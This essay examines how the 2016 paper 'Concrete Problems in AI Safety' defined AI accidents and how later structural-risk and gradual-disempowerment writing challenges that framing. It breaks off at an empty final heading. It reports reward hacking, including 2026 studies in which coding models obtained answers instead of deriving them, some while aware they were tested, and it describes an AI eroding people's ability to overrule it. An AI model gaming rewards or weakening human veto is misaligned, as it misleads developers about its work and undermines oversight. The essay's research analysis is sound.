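# "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the structural-risk critique: accidents, misuse and competitive pressure

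## What the 2016 paper counted as an accident, and what it left out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five open research problems and classes them all as accidents, meaning unintended harm that comes from the way people build a machine learning system. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published it in June 2016. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, call the paper a landmark. Its two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found the AI company Anthropic.

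Writers on AI risk often divide it into accidents and misuse. Misuse means that a person causes harm by using an AI system for a harmful or unethical purpose. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that this division obscures much harm that comes from competition and incentives. Whether their objection is fair to the 2016 paper depends on what the paper covered, what it left to others, and why.

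A machine learning system gets its behaviour from training on data or experience, while an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The objective function is the formal score that training pushes the system to maximise or minimise. For a speech recogniser it might be the share of words it gets wrong, and for a program that plays the board game Go, the probability of winning. (Both examples are Amodei's, from an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*.) In reinforcement learning, the system, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it.

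### Three wordings

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident in its abstract, introduction and section 2, in different words each time. In the abstract, accidents are "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of real-world AI systems, and the conclusion repeats this. In the introduction, the behaviour emerges when "we" specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or commit "other machine learning-related implementation errors". Section 2 describes an accident "very broadly", without listing these causes, as a case where a human designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results".

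The abstract describes accidents as "unintended" and section 2 describes them as "unexpected", a difference that matters for a company that releases a product knowing it will injure a few customers a year. The company expects the injuries but does not intend them. They could still be accidents under the abstract's wording, if one is willing to call the design poor, but they are hard to fit under section 2's. The introduction's definition is narrower than either, because it covers only mistakes in machine learning. If a hospital installs a sound diagnostic model and never shows the staff how to read its output, the resulting harm would probably not qualify.

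All three wordings assume a single designer, or a "we" who act as one, whose intention the system departs from. Amodei and colleagues then sort safety problems by "where in the process things went wrong". The process they have in mind begins when somebody writes down an objective and ends when a trained system meets unfamiliar data. It leaves out the decision that the system is ready to release, which is made by somebody who may lose money by waiting.

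### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies three places where the process can fail. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that harm follows even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The designer may know the right objective, or be able to ask someone who does, but checking it often may be impractical. Or the objective may be correct but the learning may go wrong, because there is too little data, the data is badly chosen, or the model is too simple. The paper derives five research problems from these failures and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

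Negative side effects come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because its objective gives it no reason to avoid damaging anything else. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might damage. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore looks for a general penalty on change. The crudest version penalises the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. This fails because the robot would also resist changes that other people make or that happen by themselves. A better version compares the future that follows from the robot's actual behaviour with the future that would follow if it stood still, and penalises only the difference. But standing still can do harm if the robot is halfway through carrying something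 heavy. Another proposal penalises the agent's potential influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. The paper points out that this measure can understate large effects, since the choice of whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit.

Reward hacking, too, begins with a wrong objective. The system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make new messes. Amodei described a real case to Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. In a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, the agent found a small lagoon full of targets and could circle there without finishing the race. Amodei and colleagues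 list six sources of the problem. One is Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. For example, if clean offices go with heavy use of bleach and the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Another is that a reward signal has to exist physically, in a sensor or a circuit, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it.

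"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers the objection that a bad objective may just be one designer's failure of competence, which more care next time would fix. The paper argues that it is more fruitful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard to choose, so it does not simply blame individual engineers. But each cause it lists is a property of the task, the measure or the machine. It does not consider that a designer may also pick a crude measure because the schedule allows no better one.

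Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are too expensive to check. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, and it could get every case right by asking everyone in the building about every object. Amodei said in the interview with Conn that nobody would sell such a robot, and that constant questions might "destroy the economic value of the system". The paper's main proposal is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally and has to learn signs that predict it and are easier to observe, such as visible dirt on the floor. A commercial consideration does enter here, but only as a fixed condition. Supervision is expensive, so the research question is how to manage with less of it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not address how much supervision a company ought to pay for.

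The remaining two problems concern learning. Safe exploration is about how an agent acts while it still knows little. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Very little prior knowledge can be enough to see which way of learning is safer, as in the paper's example of buying a book about tigers rather than a tiger. Engineers can often write a fixed rule to prevent a known catastrophe, such as a command that makes a robot helicopter climb when it gets too near the ground. That works when the dangers are few and the designers know them all in advance.

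Distributional shift means the system meets conditions unlike those of its training. For example, harsh chemicals that suited a factory floor could do damage in an office. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a model that learns from data with distribution p₀ and then has to work on data with distribution p*. It asks that the model often perform well on p* and detect when it is performing badly. In both interviews Amodei's example was Google's photo-captioning software, which had labelled a Black person as a gorilla after training on pictures that mostly showed white people. Amodei attributed the error to the training data and to a classifier that gave no warning of its own uncertainty. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk and was asking the questions for Conn, responded by asking whom the law should hold liable when neither the company nor its programmers wanted the harm, which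 none of the five problems helps to answer. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe have since re-read all five against real failures and made a similar complaint.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes close to economics in one short passage of its section on side effects. Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is a proxy for their real concern, "avoiding negative externalities". A negative externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who made the decision, such as smoke from a factory. Amodei and colleagues add that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to avoid it. This widens the subject, since harm now depends on other people's interests and no longer only on what the designer wanted. But they treat the robot as the party that imposes the harm, so their remedy is to build an agent that understands the other people around it and takes care not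 to harm their interests, for instance by having it work out a human's goals while the two cooperate. Economists usually apply the term to firms, and the remedies they discuss are taxes, liability and regulation. One could also apply it to the company that sells the robot, and ask who would be harmed if the company skipped a month of testing.

### What they set aside

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left these subjects out deliberately. Its introduction strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy before turning to what it calls another class of problem. Section 8 poses a question about each of privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The paper says that many of these subjects are closely related to accidents or overlap with them.

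"Abuse" in that list is what most people now call misuse. A footnote distinguishes it from security, where a criminal fooling a face recognition system is a security problem, but a criminal training a "smart hacker" program to break into a website is abuse. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves abuse to others and cites only one work on it, an open letter on autonomous weapons.

The entry on policy covers how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning, and three of the four works it cites concern automation, jobs and the digital economy. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has no entry on the reverse effect, how economic pressure influences the way companies build and release machine learning systems, and it does not include that pressure among the causes of accidents.

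*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also sets aside the extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly specified goal, that had dominated public discussion until then. It argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking these scenarios, and that invoking them invites imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) made the same case to a wider public in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, and conceded that the five problems were "minor issues today".

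### Why this scope

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew on two bodies of writing, Amodei, a co-author, told Conn. One was a scattered technical literature, with a little work on each problem. The other came from people outside machine learning, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines smarter than humans. Amodei found their work thought-provoking but wanted problems that researchers could test on the systems they had. A year later Amodei told Wiblin that the machine learning community largely thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their makers, which was "a silly state of affairs". The explicit strategy was to find problems with both a short-term and a long-term version, so that work on current systems would carry over to much more powerful ones.

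In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, Olah called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Few people took safety seriously at the time, so the aim was to collect problems that researchers already agreed were reasonable, find credible authors at several institutions, and build support. Olah spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain before publication. Olah now thinks the paper has not held up that well as a list of problems ("not really the right problems"), though it mattered for building consensus.

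These accounts explain much of the omission. The paper included a problem if sceptical engineers would accept it as real and someone could soon run an experiment on it. Rivalry between companies does poorly on the second criterion, and perhaps on the first, given that several of the paper's authors worked for companies in the business (this is an inference; none of them gives it as a reason). They kept contrasting concrete problems with speculative ones. Institutional causes of failure are concrete enough, but neither side of that argument was discussing them.

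Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, knew that incentives affect safety work, and in July 2017 he made an argument about them that the paper does not contain. He told the blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that safety research brings more benefit in the long run than in the short run and so "will tend to be underinvested in". In the same month, Wiblin reported that OpenAI was cooperating closely with its rival DeepMind to avoid a race to deploy technology before anyone had shown it to be safe. Amodei also raised a separate worry in that interview, that someone might deliberately use a safe and very capable system for the wrong ends.

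John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, later addressed competition in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which describes itself as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. It warns that competition "may pressure companies and regulators to take shortcuts on safety", and cites Boeing's 737 MAX, whose unsafe design it attributes to the effort to keep pace with competitors and whose two crashes killed 346 people. It also counts competitive pressure among the sources of "deep design flaws". Because the 2016 definition of an accident requires a design flaw, this makes competition a possible cause of accidents in that sense. The proposed research changed less than the diagnosis did, since the new heading of systemic safety mainly covers machine learning for cyber defence and for better forecasting and decisions,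 and mentions tools for auditors and for cooperation only as possible additions.

Olah's verdict on the list looks too harsh for at least one item, because reward hacking still occurs in the leading models of 2026. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard programming tasks, the language models behind today's coding agents tend to earn their reward by obtaining the answer instead of deriving it, and some continue even when they recognise that they are being tested. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports 20 long sessions each with GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in games with a planted loophole. The models often needed several games to find it, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had predicted that an agent which found an easy route to high reward would not be inclined to stop. In the *Reward Hacking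 Benchmark* (2026), the share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This spread suggests that developers' choices affect the rate, although a zero on one test doesn't show that the problem is solved, since the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the loophole in the games. The 2016 paper was right to list reward hacking, but the causes it left out are still in dispute.

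### Six failures

Some invented cases show where the definition stops. Suppose that several companies make office-cleaning robots.

| What happens | Accident in the 2016 sense? | Cause left unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess pulls a rug over a spill, and somebody slips | Yes, under all three wordings: reward hacking | Why the maker settled for so crude a measure |
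| A robot that learned its job in factories uses factory solvent in an office and burns someone's hands | Yes, under all three: distributional shift | Why the maker sold it to offices without trying it in one |
| Tests show that a robot sometimes fails to stop at stairs. The maker releases it anyway to meet a launch date, and it falls on someone | Doubtful: the harm is unintended but not unexpected | The launch date |
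| A burglar reprograms a robot to open doors at night | No, this is misuse | Why the maker left it so easy to reprogram |
| Robots from two makers, each working to its specification, get in each other's way and block a fire exit | Clearly so only under section 2 | Whose job it was to test them together |
| Every maker cuts testing from six months to one for fear of losing contracts, and injuries rise across the industry | Each injury may be; the rise is not | The fear of losing contracts |

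The robot on the stairs is harder to classify. Its fault could well be distributional shift, if the stairs in the building differ from those in training, and a researcher working from the 2016 list would know to look for that. But the maker already had the test results and released the robot anyway. Better detection of the fault would have changed nothing, because the maker was unwilling to wait. Engineers often use "accident" more widely, for any unplanned and undesired loss whatever its cause, and in that sense the fall is an accident.

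That wider usage already existed in 2016. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which traces disasters to how complex whole systems are and how tightly their parts are linked. They also describe "practical drift", in which operators and managers gradually depart from written procedure because it is more efficient, until the organisation meets a situation it can no longer handle. Theories like these treat the organisation as part of what causes the failure. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe a scheme that labels AI failures as accidental, negligent or malicious, and the release of the stair-blind robot would count as negligent. Yet when they went through 92 incidents in a public database, they counted eight with some degree of malicious intent and concluded that most incidents happen by accident. A tally of that kind would include the robot's failure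 among the accidents without showing the role of its launch date.

The cuts in testing raise a different difficulty. Suppose investigators use the 2016 categories to examine each injury separately. They find that one robot met an unfamiliar floor, another exploited its dirt sensor, and a third took a risky action while still learning. Every report could be correct and useful, but none would mention the contracts, because no single robot or designer accounts for the rise in injuries. If one maker had gone back to six months of testing, it might have lost its customers to the others, and people in those offices would have encountered the less tested robots anyway.

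Technical work could still help these companies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety research can lower the cost of building safe systems, which would relieve some of the pressure to take shortcuts. A tool that finds problems in one month instead of six would make the shortened schedule much less dangerous. But it would also give each company a reason to cut testing to a week if its competitors seemed likely to do so first.

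## The 2019 argument that accidents and misuse are not enough

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that focusing on accidents and misuse overlooks another source of harm, the incentives and circumstances under which people decide what to build and how to use it. They call their approach a structural perspective, and researchers now use the term structural risk. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, and the article, published on the law and national security website Lawfare, is meant more for people who write such plans than for people who train models.

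Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accidents" to mean harms from "AI systems behaving in unintended ways", which is close to the wording in the abstract of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their standard example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. One of their examples of misuse is a faked video meant to cause political disruption.

### The argument in five steps

1. People who think in terms of accidents or misuse tend to look at the last link in a chain of causes, which is either the system that misbehaved or the person who misused it.
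2. They therefore look for remedies at that link, such as ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for those to blame.
3. These remedies assume that some one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. It might be an engineer who took more care, or a malicious user who had no access to the technology.
4. In many situations no such agent exists. One person or company changes course, and the risk stays about where it was.
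5. Analysts should therefore also ask what shaped the situation, which means asking how AI alters people's incentives and how existing incentives alter decisions about AI.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a change in one agent's behavior often makes little difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this the starting assumption of the structural perspective, and they support it with examples rather than measurements. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

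The 2016 paper fits only part of their description. It leaves out the decision to release, but the remedies it looks for are not limited to one agent, as more patience from an engineer would be. If a researcher publishes a better way to detect unfamiliar data, every company can adopt it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe may not have had "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in mind. They never name it or any of its authors in the text of their article, and they say the division between accidents and misuse appears in "introductory discussions of AI" and in comments by scholars and journalists. They did have a connection to Amodei, since in their acknowledgements they thank OpenAI, where he then worked, for institutional support.

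### The one-agent test

The argument contains a test, here called the one-agent test, that can be applied to any particular harm. The test is whether a change in one person's or one system's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely.

Suppose five firms each supply 200 hospitals with software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A hurried version causes one serious failure a year for every 100 hospitals that use it, and a well-tested version causes one for every 500. All five firms sell the hurried version, so the 1,000 hospitals have 10 serious failures a year in total. Then one firm spends another six months on testing, and the other four offer to supply its hospitals instead.

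| What happens next | Failures a year |
|---|---|
| All 200 of the cautious firm's hospitals stay with it | 8.4 |
| Half of them switch to the other four firms | 9.2 |
| All of them switch | 10 |
| All five firms become cautious | 2 |

If the cautious firm has a share s of the market, loses a fraction r of its customers, and testing cuts its failure rate to q times the hurried rate, failures fall by the fraction s(1 − r)(1 − q). When s and q are both 0.2, failures fall by 16% if no customers leave and by nothing if they all do.

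So much depends on r, which someone could measure. Hospitals with long contracts might stay, and a firm with most of the market and loyal customers could prevent many failures on its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that the risk would hardly change in many situations, so their claim is consistent with the existence of such markets.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. Even if no hospital switches, one firm's caution removes only 16% of the failures, because it is one firm out of five. The figure would be the same if the five firms served five different countries and had never competed. A small effect from one agent's change therefore does not show that competition caused the harm. Showing that requires evidence that rivals would have filled the gap, or that the firm hurried because it expected them to.

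### How AI changes the situation people act in

A technology can raise risk while working as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways of 1914. According to one prominent account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that feared an attack could hardly wait or call up only part of its army, so largely defensive decisions helped bring on a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, but their argument doesn't depend on this account being true.

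Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack (a "second strike"). AI could help a state collect and process enough data to track another state's missiles, submarines and command systems. The other state would then fear losing its weapons to a first strike. In a crisis, it would have a reason to escalate before that happened, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting fighting more likely, even though the fighting itself might involve no AI system. They add that it "remains to be seen" how plausible this is.

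They make a similar case about cyber conflict. If AI strengthens attack more than defence, states will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. They also give economic examples. AI may create increasing returns to scale, which favour big companies and lead towards monopoly. It may also make machines more cost-effective than workers, and make personal data cheaper to collect and easier to sell.

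None of these harms would be an accident as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined the term in 2016, because every system would behave as its designer wanted. The paper did list economic consequences among the subjects it left to others.

### How the situation changes AI

Existing incentives can also cause failures that at first look purely technical. As an example within one country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, which they attribute partly to career and market pressure on the engineers. For rivalry between countries, they cite Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he expected the United States to pursue them only if its adversaries did and it then found itself at a disadvantage because those adversaries were "operating at machine speed".

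Taken literally, this rule is fairly reassuring, because two governments that both followed it would each wait for the other to start. It fails when a government cannot see what its rival has built and assumes the worst. Work's remark is also a prediction about what a government would do under pressure. It shows how one senior official reasoned, but it doesn't show that competition has already put an unsafe weapon into service.

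*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a pressure to adopt military AI that arises even if no adversary acts first. Military leaders will compare AI systems with human operators, find the AI faster and potentially cheaper, and come to think it irresponsible not to use it. As AI takes over more tasks, operations become too opaque and complex for people to oversee meaningfully. The paper calls the leaders' conclusion inevitable, which seems too strong, because the arms control it recommends only makes sense if governments can decide otherwise.

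### What they proposed

Zwetsloot and Dafoe credit discussion of accidents and misuse with spurring useful work, and they ask analysts to "complement" these two older perspectives. They accept that more or better engineers might have helped even in the Uber case, but argue that technical changes are "not sufficient by themselves".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists and historians to join the field, since many of them study how climate change, segregation or war can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. Apart from some economists, social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect them to have much to learn too, because nobody can work out a system's strategic effects without knowing what it can do.

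They also propose spending more time on shared norms and institutions that change everyone's behaviour together. Among the five software firms, a rule requiring all of them to test would cut failures from 10 to 2, and no firm would lose customers to a less careful one. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose such a rule, though regulators often lack the resources and competence. Countries have no authority above them to do this. They would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the line, find technical means to monitor it, and be able to punish a state that crossed it, and even then they might not succeed.

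Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals have managed this before, "at least for a while". The qualification fits the missile treaty, which lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The 2019 article warns that, without a structural perspective, AI policy initiatives may consider too few problems and too few solutions. It does not claim that the accident framing led machine learning researchers to neglect competition, and it offers no evidence either way about what they chose to work on.

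### Dafoe's wider version

Dafoe extended the idea in a 2020 essay on AI governance. The essay's main comparison is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these, or to find a moment just before the harm when somebody could have intervened.

Dafoe thought the importance of the structural perspective depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. If a single machine far more capable than people may emerge soon, it makes sense to focus on the few groups likely to build it and on their safety expertise. If AI spreads through the economy as steam power and electricity did, many more decisions contribute to the risk, and existing institutions matter more. Dafoe argued for a varied portfolio of research rather than a choice between the two views.

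The essay also generalised the trade-off between safety and performance to other values. When competition is intense, people may sacrifice anything they value if it slows them down. Dafoe called this value erosion, and suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

One objection is that competition often improves safety, because buyers will pay extra for a safe car or cot. On this view, the problem comes from externalities, because an unsafe AI system also endangers people who neither make nor buy it, and competition gives its makers little reason to protect them. Dafoe replied that the safety at issue is the safety beyond what helps a competitor win. A contest can erode even the competitors' own safety, much as in an auction where everyone pays their bid but only one person gets the prize.

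In the same reply, Dafoe described competitive pressure as a slope, meaning how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more and its rival's investment stays fixed. The slope is flat for a competitor far ahead or far behind, but it can be steep when the two are level and effort translates into performance. Pressure to cut safety should therefore be strong in a close contest where the neglected kind of safety wins no customers, and weak elsewhere.

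### Gradual disempowerment

By 2025 the claim that AI reshapes incentives had developed into a warning about the loss of human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of the preprint "Gradual Disempowerment", that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seizes power, and that the loss could be effectively irreversible.

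Jan Kulveit summarized the reasoning in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Economies and states serve human interests mostly because humans are extremely useful to them. When human thinking stops being useful to them, we should expect them to serve those interests less.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the scenario domain by domain before criticising it. In the economy, AI replaces human labour and then human decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated content spreads and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively but without democratic participation. Each loss can make the others worse. For example, citizens whose labour the state does not need have less leverage over it, and AI influence over culture may make it harder for them to organise.

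David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has explained the political part most fully. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Once AI does the work and the fighting, those reasons disappear. People without jobs would live on government payments and have time and cause to agitate for more. A government that tolerated this might fall behind one that restricted its citizens' liberties. Duvenaud says this could happen even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals.

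This applies the one-agent test to whole societies. A company that keeps people in charge loses business, and a state that does so loses power, to competitors that do not. Making a single AI system safer, or a single developer more careful, would not change that.

The process might begin well before AI can work without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that human workers will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it. The argument depends on both conditions, and a pattern in people's conversations with chatbots cannot establish that such teams would outcompete people working without AI.

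In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented the idea to a general audience as a danger that may be the hardest to stop.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson (2025) makes the most detailed case against the scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes Davidson calls very rough. Davidson accepts that competition could strip most people of influence, but thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what its users want, or end with a few people holding power.

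The economic objection is that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they do earn wages, copying may drive those wages down to the cost of running the hardware, because more hardware can be made quickly. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50%. Humans would also remain the audience for culture, so they could refuse whatever harmed them.

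Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that everybody losing power even though the technical problem of alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

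Kulveit has replied that owning something on paper and controlling it are different. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it spends them. An AI system that works for a ministry may serve the ministry's interests over those of the minister. Kulveit also doubts that consumers can keep culture in check, because culture largely determines what consumers want.

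Duvenaud also discussed the English aristocracy in the January 2026 interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing. It still missed most of the new wealth and, as Duvenaud understands it, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He expects the worst phase to come after a long period of comfort, when a much larger machine economy begins to run short of land or energy. By then, others may think it "criminally decadent" to devote an acre and its sunlight to a few people.

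These comparisons support less than Duvenaud needs. Dukes becoming slightly poorer is far less severe than dukes dying. English kings also didn't become ceremonial figures quietly. Parliament's side fought Charles I and executed him, and James II lost the throne in a revolution, which looks more like an open takeover than a gradual one. Duvenaud concedes the main point and admits having no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

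Much of the disagreement is about how far keeping people in charge puts a group at a competitive disadvantage. In one thought experiment, two teams of humans and AI systems compete for power. Team A tells its AI to gain as much as it can. Team B gives the same order but insists that its humans stay in control. Those who fear gradual disempowerment expect A to win. Sceptics answer that B's AI can do everything A's does and let the humans decide at the end how to use what it gained. Feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of the world's output today, and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy.

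Whether that answer works depends on whether B loses resources once or repeatedly. To use invented figures, if keeping humans in control takes a tenth of B's resources at the start and nothing afterwards, B stays at 90% of A's size. If it takes 1% every week, B is down to about 35% after two years and still shrinking. A single loss is plausible if the hard part is aligning the AI in the first place. But the loss recurs if people have to check each new generation of systems, or approve decisions that rivals leave to machines. Nobody has measured the loss, so confidence on either side is premature.

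Davidson also constructs the best case for the other side. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds more firms adapt their models for particular customers. Companies gain an advantage by deploying AI that is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Those who object use AI less, found fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this more convincing than expected. But the scenario relies on imperfect alignment, so it involves technical failure as well as competition.

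### Resistance, and a route without competition

Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios hardly resist. The feedback in them always makes matters worse, whereas in real societies a threat also provokes opposition. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects movements and counter-movements, different paths in different countries, and perhaps a sudden social break caused by the mere expectation of advanced AI.

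In Duvenaud's account, unemployed citizens agitate for a larger share, but this conflict only gives the state another reason to repress them, so the account illustrates Jedlička's complaint more than it answers it. Jedlička shows that the future could unfold in more ways than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but does not show that resistance would win. The 2019 article was more hopeful about this than its successors. It closed by arguing that rivals can cooperate once their leaders see that they share a risk.

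*The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether competition is necessary. It agrees that people could keep formal authority while losing real influence, but derives this outcome for a single AI agent with no rivals. The agent's objective requires it to keep people well off but gives little weight to their ability to overrule the agent, so eroding that ability can be its most rational strategy.

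If the derivation is right, a loss of human control would not by itself show that competitive pressure was the cause. An objective that leaves out something people care about could have the same result, and the 2016 paper covers that kind of failure. A treaty that ended all rivalry between AI developers would do nothing to prevent it.

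## Whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk

Almost every AI failure has a structural cause if you trace it back far enough. For example, an engineer might skip a check to meet a deadline that a manager set because a rival was about to release a product. It is therefore unclear whether structural risk is a third kind of risk, alongside accidents and misuse, or a perspective that can be applied to any risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it as a perspective, but some later writers treat it as a separate class of risks.

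### A perspective or a category

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structural risk mainly as a perspective on risk. They use "structural factors" to mean incentives that make harmful actions more likely, even among competent, well-meaning people. Such incentives can contribute to a car crash, or to the spread of a language model that somebody then uses for propaganda. An accident or a misuse can therefore also have structural causes. Clarke and Whittlestone infer that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other interventions.

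Their example of an accident with structural causes is the 2018 Uber crash. By their account, engineers disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overcautious next to competitors' vehicles. Clarke and Whittlestone add that the crash could also count as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence.

They also describe harms that involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as the growth of monopolies or a gradual handover of control to AI. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits these harms, so they form a separate class. But this class is much smaller than the set of all risks with structural causes, and people who argue about "structural risk" sometimes switch between the two meanings.

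*The AI risk repository* (2024) gives a rough idea of how many risks fall outside accidents and misuse. It collected risks from published documents and coded each by whether the document presented the harm as intended: 35% were intentional, 35% unintentional and 30% "other". The most common combination of cause, intent and timing, at 18% of all the risks, was a person causing harm on purpose after deployment, which is close to misuse. An AI system causing unintended harm after deployment, which is close to the usual idea of an accident, made up 14%. The 30% isn't an estimate of structural risk, because it can include risks whose intent was never specified, and because the coding covers what people have written about, which may differ a good deal from what is likely to happen.

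Clarke and Whittlestone separate AI risks that have structural causes from other risks, such as nuclear war, that AI makes more likely. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps roughly this division and adds a third group:

- Antecedent structural causes are pressures that exist before the AI hazard does. For example, a race leads a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly.
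- Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and may gradually change what they want and believe.
- Deleterious feedback loops run in both directions. Companies hurry to stay ahead, governments invest more in AI for the sake of national security, and the investment intensifies the commercial race.

The feedback loops are the most useful addition, because they suggest why a remedy might not last. If companies agreed to slow down but governments went on funding the race, the commercial pressure could return. The scheme's boundaries are less convincing. Kilian concedes that sorting cases is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and Kilian's examples of AI system causes include somebody using AI to design a bioweapon, which most people would call misuse. Kilian also introduces structural risk as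 a distinct category but later writes that it is clearer as a perspective.

Clarke eventually grew impatient with the term. In a later comment under the 2022 post, Clarke wrote that the important point was simply that things go wrong because of malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three. Each harm could be named after whatever "mostly" caused it, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

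An example supports this doubt. Suppose that 100 crashes a year have two causes, an engineer's mistake and a rushed release. The mistake alone causes 30 crashes, the rush alone causes 10, and the other 60 happen only when both are present. Eliminating mistakes would prevent 90 crashes, and eliminating rushed releases would prevent 70. These figures add up to 160, so they cannot be shares of the blame for 100 crashes. A regulator can still use them to compare how much each remedy would achieve, as Clarke and Whittlestone recommended.

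### Krueger's objection to "accident"

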